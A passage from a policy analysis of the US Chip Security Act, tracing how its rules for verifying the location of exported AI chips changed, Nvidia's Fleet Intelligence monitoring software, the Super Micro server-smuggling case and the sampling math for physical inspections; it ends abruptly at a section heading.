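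The June amendment covers chips for data centers but exempts central processors and the chips that route network traffic. It places the duties on companies that design chips and exempts those that only manufacture them, such as Taiwan's TSMC. It does not apply to chips inside the United States. That is natural for export enforcement, but a rival state in an agreement on AI would want to check American data centers too.

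### Reporting a chip that may have moved

Under the 2025 bill, license holders had to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Because they had nothing to report without such information, they had some reason not to search for it thoroughly.

The committee version of March 2026 reversed this. Its reporting clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required a report whenever a mechanism, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, still failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. The clause also covered evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism.

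Suppose a chip in Malaysia replies slowly because its connection is congested, and the delay is too long to rule out that the chip is in China. Under the 2025 wording, the exporter would have nothing to report, because a slow reply isn't credible information that the chip has moved. Under the March wording, the exporter would have to report the chip unless somebody fixed the problem in time. Exporters could no longer avoid reporting by choosing not to find out where their chips are, but the government would have to deal with false alarms.

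The June amendment then made the whole reporting duty optional. It said the final regulations "may include" a reporting requirement, while the March text had required them to include one. If Commerce left it out, companies might check chips under the Act without having to tell the government when one failed.

Commerce might leave out a requirement to report unconfirmed chips, because it would need staff to read the reports. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version of the bill would require 10 more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. It lists their tasks as writing regulations, processing license applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports to Congress, but does not mention following up on unconfirmed chips. If exporters checked a million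 chips and 1 percent remained unconfirmed after the time allowed for repairs, Commerce would have 10,000 chips to investigate, or 1,000 for each new employee. One report could cover a whole data center, so there might be far fewer investigations, but a 1 percent failure rate is very optimistic by IAPS's estimate.

CBO put the cost to companies below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a private-sector mandate as large. That estimate covers only the cost to companies without export licenses of giving Commerce information when it asks. It excludes the cost of meeting conditions for getting a license, which by law don't count as mandates, so location verification could cost companies more than $214 million a year.

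### The study of stronger mechanisms

Anything not yet feasible when the Act becomes law would be left to a later stage, in which Commerce studies how to improve the first mechanisms. The 2025 bill gave it a year for this study and named three subjects: preventing tampering, verifying workloads, and modifying how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally. For each method, Commerce had to analyze the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and any new vulnerabilities. It also had to estimate what it would cost someone to defeat the method on a large scale, a useful figure that few published proposals provide.

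The 2025 bill said that if the study identified suitable mechanisms, Commerce "shall" require them within two years. By March 2026, "shall" had become "may", and Commerce had two years instead of one to complete the first study. The June amendment has Commerce repeat the study annually for three more years and support research, including on models of how an attacker might behave.

The June amendment keeps the analysis of costs and tampering but no longer mentions workload verification or modifying stolen chips. Commerce could still study either one under a clause that covers any other method it thinks appropriate, but it would not have to.

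This is probably the most important deletion for international agreements. An agreement would depend heavily on checking what chips compute, and the 2025 bill would have required a US agency to examine the available methods and publish most of its findings. The mandatory part of the 2026 text promotes deploying checks that already exist. Whether it also advances harder verification technology would depend on what officials chose to study.

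### Records, kill switches and hardware changes

All the published texts from the 2025 bill to the June amendment allow but do not require Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. The 2025 bill let Commerce demand this information only from license holders. The June amendment also lets Commerce demand it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security.

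Rehman, who opposes the rapid development of AI and says she has no legal experience, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would also help current enforcement, because officials would know which chips should be responding. The benefit for a treaty is less certain, because the record would start with future exports of American chips and other governments would have to trust a list that the United States had compiled.

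The 2025 bill had no clause on kill switches, which disable a chip remotely. Its study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips could have led to a kill switch. The July 2025 draft added a clause, retained in the June 2026 amendment, stating that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

This clause prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require kill switches, but it doesn't forbid Commerce to require them under another law, and the June text leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. The clause therefore offers limited reassurance to foreign buyers worried about remote shutdown.

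Under the same part of the bill, Commerce need not require physical changes to hardware for location verification. The delay-based method probably needs none. The clause rules out little that Commerce could have required in the first year, because chips take years to design. It matters more over a longer period, since secure clocks or better protection against key extraction might need new hardware.

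### When the duties could take effect

Most of the deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. The dates below are based on the president signing it on December 31, 2026, and Commerce using all the time it has. The last column applies the 2025 bill's deadlines to the same signing date.

| Duty | Latest date, June 2026 text | Latest date, May 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms to Congress | July 29, 2027 | No such report |
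| Proposed regulations | September 27, 2027 | No such deadline |
| First mechanisms for exported chips | December 31, 2027 | June 29, 2027 |
| Reporting of suspected diversion or tampering | December 31, 2027, if Commerce includes it | June 29, 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2027 |
| Stronger mechanisms for exported chips | December 31, 2030, if Commerce chooses | December 31, 2029, if the study finds suitable ones |
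| Record of chip locations and users | Optional, no deadline | Optional, no deadline |

The date for stronger mechanisms assumes that they result from the first study. Commerce would complete the last annual study by the end of 2031, so a requirement based on it could come as late as December 31, 2033. Rehman thinks these periods are far too long given how fast AI is advancing, and wants the public to press Commerce to act sooner, as the text allows.

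The first requirement would apply to chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It would cover chips already abroad when it takes effect only if they changed hands or crossed a border again. In practice, it would not cover the smuggled chips already in China. It would also not cover several years of legal exports unless their owners accept the checks voluntarily.

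### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for US chip companies, has called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This was a serious objection to the 2025 bill, which would have required working location verification on every exported chip within six months, even though the public evidence then consisted of small experiments.

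The objection is weaker against the 2026 text. The first mechanisms must be feasible on the day of enactment, and exporters who can't make delay checks work could use audits. Inspecting a data center may be expensive, but it is possible. Nvidia also told Foster privately that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report.

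The association's call for tests at scale and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's Catch-22 reply both still have some merit. A large trial would do more to settle the dispute than further argument. The 2026 text doesn't require one, but it does require Commerce to assess the candidate mechanisms before proposing regulations.

If IAPS is right that deployment would take six months, Commerce could have delay-based location verification working within the Act's one-year deadline. If deployment takes two to four years, as the longer estimate suggests, exporters would have to rely mostly on audits and company statements when the requirement first takes effect.

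Geolocation firms side with the sponsors. They understand the technology, but a federal requirement would create a large market for their products, so their assurances cannot replace independent tests.

Rehman makes the opposite criticism, that companies could satisfy the bill too easily. The text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a recent smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. The article uses the case to argue for the bill, but the case also suggests a weakness in audits, one of the mechanisms the bill would accept, because an inspector who only counted servers and read labels might have been fooled.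 Commerce could solve much of this in its regulations by requiring surprise visits and checks of individual chips.

### Security holes and lost sales

Opponents also worry that the mechanisms would give attackers a new way into the chips. Software that answers messages from an outside server can contain bugs, and a bug in firmware shared by millions of chips would be serious. Commerce's record of where the chips are and who uses them would also be an attractive target for spies.

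Part of the sponsors' answer is in the June amendment, which says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording allows some small loss of security. Commerce must also examine new vulnerabilities when it studies stronger mechanisms. These provisions help against a deliberate backdoor, but they can't prevent programming errors.

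The risk depends on the mechanism. An audit adds no software to the chip. A delay check requires only a signed reply from the chip and doesn't have to let anyone send it commands, so the added risk could be small if engineers keep the new code simple. A mechanism that could shut the chip down would be much more dangerous, because an attacker who took control of it could disable a data center.

The other main worry is lost sales. Buyers who don't want to report to Washington could turn to chips from other countries, which would cost American companies money and reduce US influence over how others build AI. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to keep the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry.

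The sponsors' 2025 bill stated that better security could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to more countries. The June amendment requires Commerce to send Congress any recommendations it has for relaxing controls on chips with approved mechanisms. This can appeal both to those who want fewer chips in China and to those who want more exports elsewhere, which may help explain the unanimous committee vote. But the amendment doesn't guarantee any exporter an easier license.

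The amendment also includes a way out. Commerce would compare foreign chips with American ones each year and could waive the requirements, but only if it found all of the following:

- the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with US national security interests;
- other export-control powers have not dealt with the problems caused by foreign chips that escape the requirements.

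It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce would instead have had to first use a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and could have granted a waiver only if that failed.

Demand for Nvidia's chips is strong enough to support a large smuggling trade, so a cheap and reliable location check seems unlikely to drive away many honest buyers soon. More could leave as foreign chips improve. The number would also depend on which mechanism Commerce chose, because buyers might mind a few timed messages much less than regular inspector visits.

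The bill's supporters think the known smuggling cases outweigh these costs. A week before the committee vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the effort new urgency. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them. The indictment and Mast's argument make it harder to defend leaving things as they are, but they don't show which mechanism would work best.

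### The route through the defense bill

A bill with unanimous support in committee can still fail because neither chamber finds time for it. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) offers a better chance, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the NDAA. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

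Opposition weakened in November after allegations about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures as candidates for the defense bill. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was moving toward consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

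Senator Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, was the main obstacle left in Congress. On December 3 he signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal added that negotiators might release the combined defense bill within days.

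The package would combine the Chip Security Act with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (U.S. House, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) would press allied countries to match US limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment.

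Faisal describes the Chip Security Act in the package as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that is accurate, the negotiators have kept the choice of mechanisms. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three bills, said any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Her proposal is closer to the May 2025 bill than to the June 2026 text, under which a chip might carry no tag and an auditor might visit it periodically instead.

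The White House has not publicly endorsed the Act. Its position matters because in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defense bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the 2026 defense bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. His estimate covers the measures as a group, and lawmakers could still trade away the Chip Security Act for one of the others.

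Both chambers still have to pass the combined bill, and the president has to sign it, before Commerce's one-year deadline starts.

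## Nvidia's path from opposition to required location checks

On November 30, 2026, while Congress was still negotiating the defense bill, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring data-center chips. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, and customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

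In 2025 Nvidia declined to endorse the Chip Security Act and published a statement against remote controls in chips. But it did not object in principle to monitoring software that customers could choose to run. The new requirement removes that choice for one group of customers.

### Nvidia's objections in 2025

Nvidia at first denied there was a problem, with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying on a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Transformer. That July the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, and TechNet, another trade group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation.

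Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* followed in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about its chips' security. Nvidia said its chips did not have, and never should have, kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a device). It argued that a control built into every chip is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and owners couldn't remove. As a warning, it cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the mere existence of government backdoors damaged users' confidence.

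This is a good argument against kill switches, but it doesn't apply to delay-based location verification, which the statement never mentions. Signing a random number doesn't give anyone control over the chip. Transformer pointed out that the bill didn't require a kill switch, though it ordered a study of ways to modify stolen chips, which gave Nvidia some reason to worry.

Nvidia also left room to change its position. It said it supported open software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent, and that optional features, such as those for finding a lost phone, were not backdoors.

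### From an optional tool to a required one

By December 2025 Nvidia had built software of this kind. The company had been demonstrating the location feature privately for some months and confirmed this on December 10, according to a Reuters story in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. In a blog post, Nvidia described the software as an opt-in service for spotting power spikes, overheating and failing parts. It didn't mention smuggling or signal delay there, and it stressed that its chips have no hardware tracking technology.

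Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-center chips. It named the cloud companies Lambda and IREN as early users. That autumn, Nvidia reportedly made location checks a condition of partner status in Southeast Asia.

The November 30 requirement was part of a wider overhaul at Nvidia. The company created the post of chief compliance officer, said it would apply BIS's new remote access rule worldwide, and backed legislation to give that rule a firmer legal basis. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

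### What the software collects and proves

Fleet Intelligence consists of an agent, which is a program the customer installs on each server, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), the agent records each chip's power use, temperature, speed, memory and errors, along with the state of the server's processor, disks and network. It sends these readings to the cloud service, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. The readings show how hard a chip is working, but Nvidia doesn't describe any feature that would identify who is renting the chip or what they are computing.

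The service also attests each chip's identity. Nvidia describes the process as follows:

1. The agent collects measurements from the chip that describe the firmware and configuration it is running.
2. The chip signs these measurements using certificates that trace back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence over a secure channel to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. That service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

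The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks. A pass means a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware produced the evidence. The customer can't fake a pass by editing the agent, because the signature depends on a secret in the chip. Nvidia doesn't describe similar protection for the other readings, so an owner with full control of the server could probably falsify them.

### How it checks location

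Attestation doesn't show where a chip is. Reuters reported that the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with servers run by Nvidia. A company official said this would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services can. That is probably enough to identify the country, which is what export enforcement mostly needs.

Nvidia has published very little else about the method. Neither its manual for the agent, *Usage*, nor its dashboard guide, *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, describes a delay measurement. They describe "compute zones", which group machines in similar locations, but the customer assigns each machine to a zone, so someone could move a server to Shenzhen and leave it labeled "Malaysia".

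The feature could exist even though neither manual mentions it. In a delay check, the remote server does the timing, so Nvidia might not need to add a location component to the agent. The April 2026 version of the agent has a component for attestation but none named for location. It also stores the address of an Nvidia server for nonces, which are single-use random numbers like those a timed challenge would need.

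Nvidia hasn't said which reply it times, and the difficulty of cheating the check depends on this. If it times only an ordinary network reply from the server, a smuggler could keep a server in Malaysia and run a modified agent on it that forwards attestation requests to chips in China and returns their genuine signatures. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to time how long the chip's own signature takes to arrive.

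Timing a full attestation would be difficult because collecting the evidence also takes time, and that time may vary between runs. Timing a short signed reply that requires no other computation would work much better.

Nvidia has also not published the number of its timing servers, their positions or any accuracy figures. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, but this is a CSET estimate for delay-based checks in general, not a test result for Fleet Intelligence. The software's growth to 100,000 chips is therefore good evidence that monitoring works on a large scale, but it is almost no evidence of how well the location check works against a smuggler.

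### Who sees the results and who controls the chip

The customer's staff see the results in Nvidia's cloud portal. Nvidia hosts the data and also collects anonymous fault data from all users, which it plans to use to predict failures. Stanciuc writes that the records are used in BIS audits, but Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS would get them from Nvidia or from the customer.

BIS would have better evidence if it got the results directly from Nvidia instead of the customer and compared them with Nvidia's sales records. The customer can download its inventory as a spreadsheet file, which is easy to edit, and can choose how long the service keeps data (the default is 365 days). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will receive any data outside audits.

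Nvidia publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone read and modify it. Customers can also save sample output to their own disks to see what the agent collects. Nvidia hasn't promised to publish the code of its cloud service. A foreign government could check what leaves a server in its territory, but it would have to trust Nvidia about how the service calculates a location from a delay.

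According to Nvidia, the software can't change a chip's settings or disable it. The software only reads data, and Nvidia's servers can't write anything back to the chip. This keeps the promise the company made in August 2025. Nvidia therefore can't shut down a chip that fails the location check and would have to respond in some other way, such as withholding future sales or telling BIS.

The customer, however, can stop the reporting at any time with a single command, "unenroll", which deletes the agent's credentials and the addresses it reports to. Nvidia intends the command for machines being retired or moved to another monitoring service, but a smuggler could use it just before shipping a server to China. The daily attestations would then stop, and Nvidia could notice within about a day if someone was looking and knew that the machine should still be running.

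### Chips and customers outside the requirement

Fleet Intelligence can monitor more kinds of chips than it can attest. The table shows its support for Nvidia's recent generations, according to the agent's manual and the May 2026 announcement.

| Generation | Example | Passes the agent's installation check | Listed as supported by the service | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No | No |
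| Ada Lovelace | L40S | Yes | No | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lack of attestation for Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, is a serious gap. An H200 can now be legal in one Chinese data center and illegal in another, so it is especially useful to know which chip is responding to a location check.

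Reuters reported that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than earlier generations, and that Nvidia was examining options for the older chips. Five months later, Nvidia's service still couldn't attest the older chips. Their hardware doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the 2025 prototype of delay-based location verification ran on an H100, which is one of them.

The requirement also leaves out many customers. It applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, like Megaspeed, and not to American cloud companies' data centers abroad or to universities and businesses that run their own servers. A short-lived shell company would probably never install the agent. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products are where they should be, which might catch some of these cases.

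The 100,000 chips are fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia hasn't said how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States or belong to generations the service can attest.

### What the announcement leaves open

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no consequence for companies that refuse. Nvidia also didn't define "neocloud" in the announcement or say whether the requirement covers chips that customers already own. If the requirement covers only new purchases, it will take years to reach most of the chips in use.

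The obvious penalty would be refusing to sell more chips. Demand is so strong that few neoclouds would risk losing their supply over free monitoring software. But a company set up to divert one large purchase wouldn't care about future sales. To deter that kind of buyer, Nvidia would have to confirm that the first batch of chips is reporting from the right place before shipping the next.

Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, said his company would promise to implement the software if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He worried, though, that the new US rules would delay honest customers who had already passed screening. For him the software's main attraction is easier access to chips, and he would have little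 reason to keep it running once they arrived unless Nvidia or BIS checked.

### Foster's account and Huang's testimony

Representative Bill Foster, the House bill's Democratic co-lead, was already planning location verification legislation ten days before the sponsors introduced the bill, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). According to Newsroom America's summary, he told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia staff had privately called the bill's measures feasible.

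Foster is an advocate describing a private conversation, and it isn't clear which version of the bill the staff meant. If they were talking about the 2025 text, they meant that Nvidia could put location verification on every exported chip, which the trade associations disputed. If they were talking about the 2026 text, they conceded much less, because that version also accepts audits and company statements. Foster's account is still plausible, because Nvidia was demonstrating a location feature by late 2025, which it would hardly have done if its engineers thought the idea unworkable.

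Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, two days after House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. In his prepared statement, he planned to say that Nvidia hadn't knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

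This reverses Huang's 2025 claim that there was no evidence of diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

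Huang's admission helps the case for location checks more than any technical detail Nvidia has released. His defense also depends on what the company knew, which is central to its legal liability for resales. Routine location checks would mean Nvidia knew more. If a seller gets daily reports from a customer's chips and thousands of them stop reporting, it will find it harder to say it didn't know about a resale.

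### AMD, Intel and the rest of the industry

Nvidia's requirement applies only to its own products, and AMD, its main American competitor in AI chips, has not publicly matched it. IAPS thought, however, that AMD's existing chips could probably support delay-based checks. If Nvidia enforces its requirement strictly, a foreign neocloud that dislikes monitoring could buy from AMD instead. The Chip Security Act would remove that option by placing the same duties on every company that designs covered chips. Nvidia might therefore come to prefer a law that also covers its competitors over a policy of its own.

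Intel has built part of the necessary technology for another purpose, an attestation service for customers with sensitive data. In one version, Intel checks the evidence from the server's main processor but sends the evidence from the Nvidia chip to Nvidia's attestation service. A customer who used this version to get an independent check would still rely on Nvidia to verify the Nvidia chip.

This dependence on Nvidia is tolerable for export enforcement because the US government can investigate the company and punish it for false reports. A rival government that wanted to rely on the same results could do neither.

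### Why Nvidia changed its position

The monitoring software exists because operators with thousands of chips want to know which are overheating, failing or sitting idle. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the alerts and health reports, and Nvidia markets much the same monitoring and attestation under the name GPU Health. But an honest operator already knows where its data centers are, so it has little use for a delay measurement that checks their location. Customer demand also can't explain why Nvidia would make the software compulsory.

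The threat of legislation is a better explanation for the location feature. Nvidia demonstrated it within months of the bill's introduction and of the White House AI Action Plan. The timing doesn't prove the connection, since the company may have begun work earlier. But Reuters described the software as a possible answer to calls from the White House and Congress, and the feature does roughly what the bill's sponsors wanted.

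The compliance scandals fit both the choice of foreign neoclouds and the date of the announcement, which neither explanation accounts for. Megaspeed is a foreign neocloud, and Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that documents showed $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reportedly forced Huang to resign, set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and reinstated him 11 days after he left. Nvidia announced the requirement a week later, the day before his closed-door questioning in the House. BIS's remote access rule, which also concerns data centers abroad, had taken effect on November 19, but Fleet Intelligence would do little to help Nvidia comply because the software doesn't identify who is renting the chips.

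Nvidia may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules. A software check that it designs and runs itself is much easier for the company to accept than a mandate for new hardware or a ban on sales to whole regions. The announcement is consistent with this motive. Nvidia explicitly supported legislation on remote access, but on smuggling it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration, and it didn't endorse the Chip Security Act in that passage.

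The most likely explanation is a combination of these motives, in which Nvidia built a product its customers wanted, added location checks because Congress was threatening to require them, and made the software mandatory for foreign neoclouds when the Megaspeed affair became a danger to the company. It is less clear whether Nvidia now accepts location verification or is offering the minimum that might satisfy lawmakers. Nvidia's behavior would show this more clearly if Congress dropped the Chip Security Act from the defense bill. If the company had accepted verification, it would still set a start date, extend attestation to Hopper chips and let outsiders test the location check.

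## Physical inspections compared with delay measurement

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose whether to check a chip's location by timing its replies or by inspecting it in person. Slow connections don't affect in-person inspections, but inspectors may be deceived. In March 2026, federal prosecutors accused three men of fooling inspectors with servers that didn't work.

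### The Super Micro replicas

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, and Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

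According to Converge Digest, the indictment covers about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of those machines went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Patel writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) that the servers contained H200 and B200 chips and passed through a shell buyer in Southeast Asia.

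The men allegedly used thousands of dummy servers to hide the missing machines from inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the dummies as non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report for Reuters that surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to move labels to the dummies. During one inspection, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Prosecutors say the men were trying to deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff as well as US officials.

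Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to smuggle goods. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial is now set for March 2027, according to Patel. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's part in it or confirm every detail of the indictment.

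The trick was known before the indictment. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. Surprise visits would leave less time for this, but a smuggler who kept replicas permanently in the racks wouldn't need advance warning.

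A serial number on a sticker identifies a chip only if nobody has moved or copied the sticker. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering, check that the equipment runs, and compare the staff they meet with a list of names submitted beforehand. They also suggest a stronger test, in which inspectors first screen chips by serial number and then request attestation from a powered-on chip, which uses its key to sign a random number from the inspector. A replica would fail because it doesn't have the key. The inspector would first need to disconnect the server from outside networks, because a connected server could forward the number to the real chip in China and return that chip's signature.

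### Checking a random sample

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip at a large site. Suppose that 5 percent of the chips are missing and an inspector picks chips at random from the inventory. Each pick has a 95 percent chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that 60 picks all do is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954,

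or about 95 percent. The size of the site hardly matters. Sixty checks work about as well on 100,000 chips as on 1,000, which makes sampling very efficient at big data centers. Small thefts are harder to find: if only 1 percent of the chips are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same confidence.

The picks have to be independent. A typical AI server holds eight chips, and smugglers usually take whole servers, so an inspector who opens eight servers and reads the numbers of all 64 chips has in effect made only eight checks. The chance of finding a gap then falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent.

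Replicas break the calculation in a different way, because it assumes that an inspector who looks for a missing chip will notice that it is missing. If a replica stands in its place and the inspector recognizes it with probability *s*, the chance of exposing the diversion becomes

1 − (1 − 0.05*s*)⁶⁰.

| Chance of recognizing each replica | Chance that 60 checks expose the diversion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
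| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% |

Checking more chips doesn't help if the inspector can't recognize replicas. The middle rows are probably too optimistic, because they treat each replica as an independent chance of detection. Replicas from one workshop look alike, so an inspector who misses the first will probably miss the rest. If there is a 10 percent chance that the inspector knows how to spot this kind of replica, the overall chance of detection is about 10 percent, rather than the 26 percent calculated by assuming independence. Sixty careful attestation checks are therefore far more useful than reading thousands of serial numbers from labels.

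An inspector also needs an accurate list of the chips at a site to sample from. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's license and export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not what is at a site today, and that its general recordkeeping rules don't cover inventory logs. As an exception, foreign data centers approved under one program must keep these logs and report twice a year. Elsewhere, the list may come from the owner, who can leave off any diverted chips.

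### CSET's four criteria

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a study of the options, *Tracking AI Chips*. As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, they considered five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site;
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to be checked;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
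- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network-topology methods and delay measurement.

They held that an effective method must be, roughly, verifiable (someone other than the owner can check the result), accurate (the result is precise enough to be useful), secure (cheating is hard) and repeatable (the check works repeatedly). Only physical inspections and delay measurement met all four criteria. The other methods all failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

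Those failures occur because a video feed, an inventory file or a satellite position reaches the regulator through equipment that the owner controls. That control matters much less in delay measurement, where the chip signs its reply and a remote server times it. The Super Micro case shows that a physical inspection should pass on security only if the inspector tests the hardware itself.

CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria. This is stricter than the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which would also let Commerce accept a company's signed statement that its chips are accounted for. In the Super Micro case, a defendant is an executive of the company that built the servers, so a statement from the seller's management may be least reliable when chips have been diverted.

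### Ten million scenarios

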